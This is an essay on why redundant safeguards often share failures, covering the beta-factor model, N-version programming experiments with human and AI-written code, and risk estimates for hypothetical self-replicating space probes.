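Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this, called the beta-factor model. Let p be the chance that a given safeguard fails, k the number of safeguards, and β the share of failures that hit all of them together. The chance that every safeguard fails is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

With p = 10^-6, k = 3 and β = 0.01, shared failures contribute 10^-8 and independent ones about 10^-18. The total is 10^-8, ten billion times the figure for full independence, even though 99% of failures are independent.

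With β = 0.01, a probe that keeps three copies of its blueprint averages a hundred wrong bits per blueprint, rather than the one faulty blueprint in 10^8 calculated earlier. A checksum computed at home would still reject such a blueprint, so the probe's safety would depend on whether the same fault could also disable the checksum.

More spares hardly help. With ten instead of three, the independent part falls to about 10^-60, but the total stays at 10^-8. To bring the shared part to 10^-60 as well, β would have to be 10^-54. If failures are independent, the protection needed grows only with the logarithm of the copy count, as calculated earlier. Otherwise the designer has to reduce β, and a longer check doesn't do that.

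The model is crude because it includes only faults that hit one safeguard or all of them. A real fault might hit two out of three, which is enough to defeat a majority vote. The formula also doesn't give the size of β, which has to come from experience with similar equipment.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One way to avoid shared bugs is to have several people write the same program separately and choose among the outputs by vote. This is called N-version programming, and it works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a test of whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases and was then run on a million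 more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined at that stage all appeared in programs from both universities.

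Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They said the programming process was casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than the programs from the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested whether programs failed independently. The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input.

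The critics had a point about size, because the programs were under about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. But a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, then tested 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the original programs and concluded that minor changes in how people developed the software would not have made much difference.

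Voting still helps when programs share faults. Knight and Leveson report that a single program failed on average in 7 tests out of 10,000, while three programs voting together failed in 0.4, an improvement by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 600. In the beta-factor model, this result corresponds to about 6% of each program's failures being shared.

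In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI systems. Forty-eight programs in three programming languages passed the 200 trial cases. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

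Voting among groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting prevented the failures caused by faults in only one program, but not those caused by a shared fault.

The benefit depends on how different the programs are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve AI models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement it would have given if their failures had been independent, and less than 30% when all three came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. This is a problem for a probe because extreme conditions are also hard to test.

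### When radiation defeats a vote

Independence is a more reasonable assumption for parts that wear out. The NASA-led study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* accepts it for physical wear but says it doesn't automatically hold for software. Some kinds of hardware are intermediate cases.

In a programmable chip, for example, memory cells determine how the circuits are connected. Designers often protect such a chip by building three copies of a circuit and taking a majority vote of their outputs. But if radiation flips a bit in this memory, it can change the wiring. One flipped bit might connect wires from two of the three copies and make both wrong, and they would then outvote the correct one.

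Sterpone and Violante analysed this problem in 2005 and found that up to 13% of single radiation upsets could get past triple redundancy, according to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an article on error correction in self-replicating machines. That is an upper figure for one type of chip, and a probe could use other types. But it is far above the 1% assumed in the beta-factor example, even though engineers chose triple redundancy specifically to stop single faults.

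### Faults in the original design

A fault in the original design is in every probe from the start, whereas a copying error starts in one probe and can be inherited only by that probe's descendants. A single design mistake in Intel's 1993 Pentium chip caused between three and five million processors to get some divisions wrong. Manufacturing defects, by contrast, cause about one chip in a thousand to corrupt data silently.

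The designers make the design only once, so the chance of a design fault doesn't increase with N. Suppose the checking program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a fault that lets every error through. If the checker works, u is 5 × 10^-25, and a galactic mission will almost certainly have no undetected errors. If it doesn't, u is 10^-5, and the mission will have about a million. The chance of at least one undetected error is therefore about one in a thousand. For 10^21 copies it is still about one in a thousand, though a faulty checker would then let through 10^16 errors.

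Across many such missions, each with a newly designed checker, the average of 1,000 errors per galaxy is misleading, because 999 missions in 1,000 have none. If every mission used the same checker, either all of them would be safe or none would.

A design fault can also stay hidden for a long time and then appear everywhere. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a widely used Java search program with a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it caused trouble only with very large lists. In a probe, the trigger might be a generation counter that runs out of digits. Every line of descent would reach that point after the same number of generations, even if the probes had never been in contact.

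A shared fault doesn't make one probe differ from another, so it isn't evolution. It matters for evolution mainly because it can disable the checks that catch ordinary copying errors, and those errors then begin to make the probes differ.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A designer who calculates a very low risk may have made a mistake in the calculation. Ord and colleagues wrote about this problem in connection with particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. They point out that a risk calculation gives the chance of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

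P(event) = P(event given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(event given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Let the event be that probes evolve, and suppose that the designers calculate a risk of 10^-15. If there is a 10^-3 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and a 10^-1 chance that probes evolve if it does, the total is

10^-15 × 0.999 + 10^-1 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-4

Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. Improving the calculated risk to 10^-50 would leave the total at 10^-4.

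Such tiny figures also come up in debates about collider safety. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The chance that such an estimate is mistaken is far greater than 10^-40.

A flaw rate of 10^-3 isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Another study found mistakes, mostly in rounding and transcription, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Many of these wouldn't change a paper's conclusion, so the rate of serious flaws is lower than 11%.

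Ord and colleagues divide flaws into those of calculation, model and theory. A probe designer might miscalculate by using an error rate per bit as the rate per probe. The designer might also use a mistaken model that treats failures as independent or leaves out machine faults that copy themselves.

Their example of a model that left something out is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The designers were experts who knew the stakes were high, but they neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. As a result, the explosion was equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT instead of the 4 to 8 million they expected.

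Theory errors are harder to imagine in advance. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactive decay supplies heat. A probe designer relies on well-tested mathematics for the checksum but on much less certain knowledge of how machines age over thousands of years.

### Objections to the argument

Ord and colleagues point out that when a calculated risk is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. This is their reply to the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the risk is lower than calculated. Likewise, the chance of a flaw should lower an extremely high estimate, such as a calculation that evolution is 99.9999% certain. The argument therefore also applies to Benford's claim that probes must mutate, and it doesn't show that evolution is likely. Even with the pessimistic numbers above, the chance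 that the probes never evolve is 99.99%.

Another objection is that the argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way a pencil could do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. This reply works less well for probes, because copying errors are a plausible way for them to evolve. Whether a 10^-4 risk is acceptable then depends on what the mission is worth and how bad the outcome would be, and the formula doesn't determine either.

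The argument may be flawed, as its authors admit. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that the designers should have accepted the figure of 10^-15 after all. The remaining 10% chance that the argument is sound still gives an overall risk of about 10^-5, which is a tenth of the argument's original result and far above 10^-15.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows the last two numbers. Retraction rates are at best a rough guide to P(flawed), and Ord and colleagues concede that there is very little basis for estimating the risk if the argument is flawed. The table shows how much the result depends on these two numbers.

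| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-15 | 10^-3 | 10^-1 | 10^-4 |
| 10^-50 | 10^-3 | 10^-1 | 10^-4 |
| 10^-15 | 10^-2 | 10^-1 | 10^-3 |
| 10^-15 | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 10^-9 |
| 10^-15 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 10^-12 |

The 10^-1 figure needs particular care because many flaws would barely matter. If the designers' answer is too low by a factor of 10,000, the true risk is still only 10^-11. A useless checker would be much worse, letting through a million errors in a galactic mission. If one error in a thousand produces a viable variant, that means about a thousand viable variants. Even then, the chance of cumulative evolution could be well below 10^-1 unless the probes keep replacing one another after the galaxy is full.

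Accelerator safety also shows that a flawed argument can have a correct conclusion. One safety study for an American collider put the risk from one kind of disaster below 2 × 10^-9 per year. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the study treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 10^-12 per year.

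*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough numbers on the grounds that risk assessment often has nothing better, and that doing nothing is also a choice. That is a fair reason to estimate the two numbers, but not to trust the exact result. The 10^-4 is best taken as a warning against being as confident as a calculated 10^-15 would suggest.

### What could reduce the remaining risk

Using checks with different designs can reduce the share of failures common to all of them. Four of the Space Shuttle's five computers compared results with one another, while the fifth ran separately written software as a backup. A probe could likewise use two checkers with different processors, programs and mathematical methods, and build a copy only if both accepted the blueprint.

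Two checkers can still share a mistaken specification. If it wrongly allows a generation counter to return to zero, both will approve a probe whose counter does so. Some software developers have written two specifications separately and compared them before writing any programs. The comparison can reveal disagreements, but not a misunderstanding common to both specifications. AI systems used as designers may also share misunderstandings, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors.

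The same limit applies to separate safety arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 10^-3 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 10^-6. If 10% of flaws are common to both, that chance rises to about 10^-4. A second argument is therefore most valuable when it relies on different assumptions. In a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, the first argument was that any tiny black holes would decay. The second was that, even if they didn't, cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes, and their effects would have been visible in dense stars.

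Long tests can find fairly common faults, but no practical test can confirm an error rate as low as a galactic mission needs. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments also can't justify the assumption that failures are independent when the required reliability is extremely high.

Engineers can learn more from near misses than from complete failures. If errors are independent, two of three blueprint copies will be wrong at the same bit in about 3% of blueprints, the rate given earlier for a majority vote. Engineers should therefore see about 30 cases in 1,000 tests. If they saw 300, they would know the copies shared a problem, but a count of 30 would not rule out a rare fault that damages all three copies at once.

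The equipment that reads the test results also has to be reliable. Rosenthal (2008), in *Bit Preservation*, notes that to check an exabyte of stored data (8 × 10^18 bits), the comparisons must have less than one chance in 10^19 of an error. Tests also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, and they are usually too short to reproduce a 10,000-year flight.

Distant probes could catch local faults by comparing checksums over radio. A burst of radiation in one system won't damage a probe a thousand light-years away, and a bad chip in one probe won't affect another's measurements. If 128 out of 1.4 × 10^11 probes have inherited an error, a randomly chosen partner has about a one in a billion chance of sharing it, so nearly every comparison with an affected probe would reveal the error.

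Close relatives are less useful for comparison because they may have inherited the same error. If the first copy was wrong, half the population carries the mistake, and a vote among all the probes would be a tie. The probes would need the original checksum to tell which half was right. If the fault is in the original design, every probe has it, so comparing them can't reveal it.

A message takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and a variant can make many copies in that time. A probe whose error has disabled its radio or the code that accepts corrections won't respond. If probes can repair each other's blueprints remotely, a faulty repair could spread a local error through the network. Probes that only compare checksums, and don't copy themselves when the checksums differ, avoid this danger, but a false alarm could stop all of them from copying.
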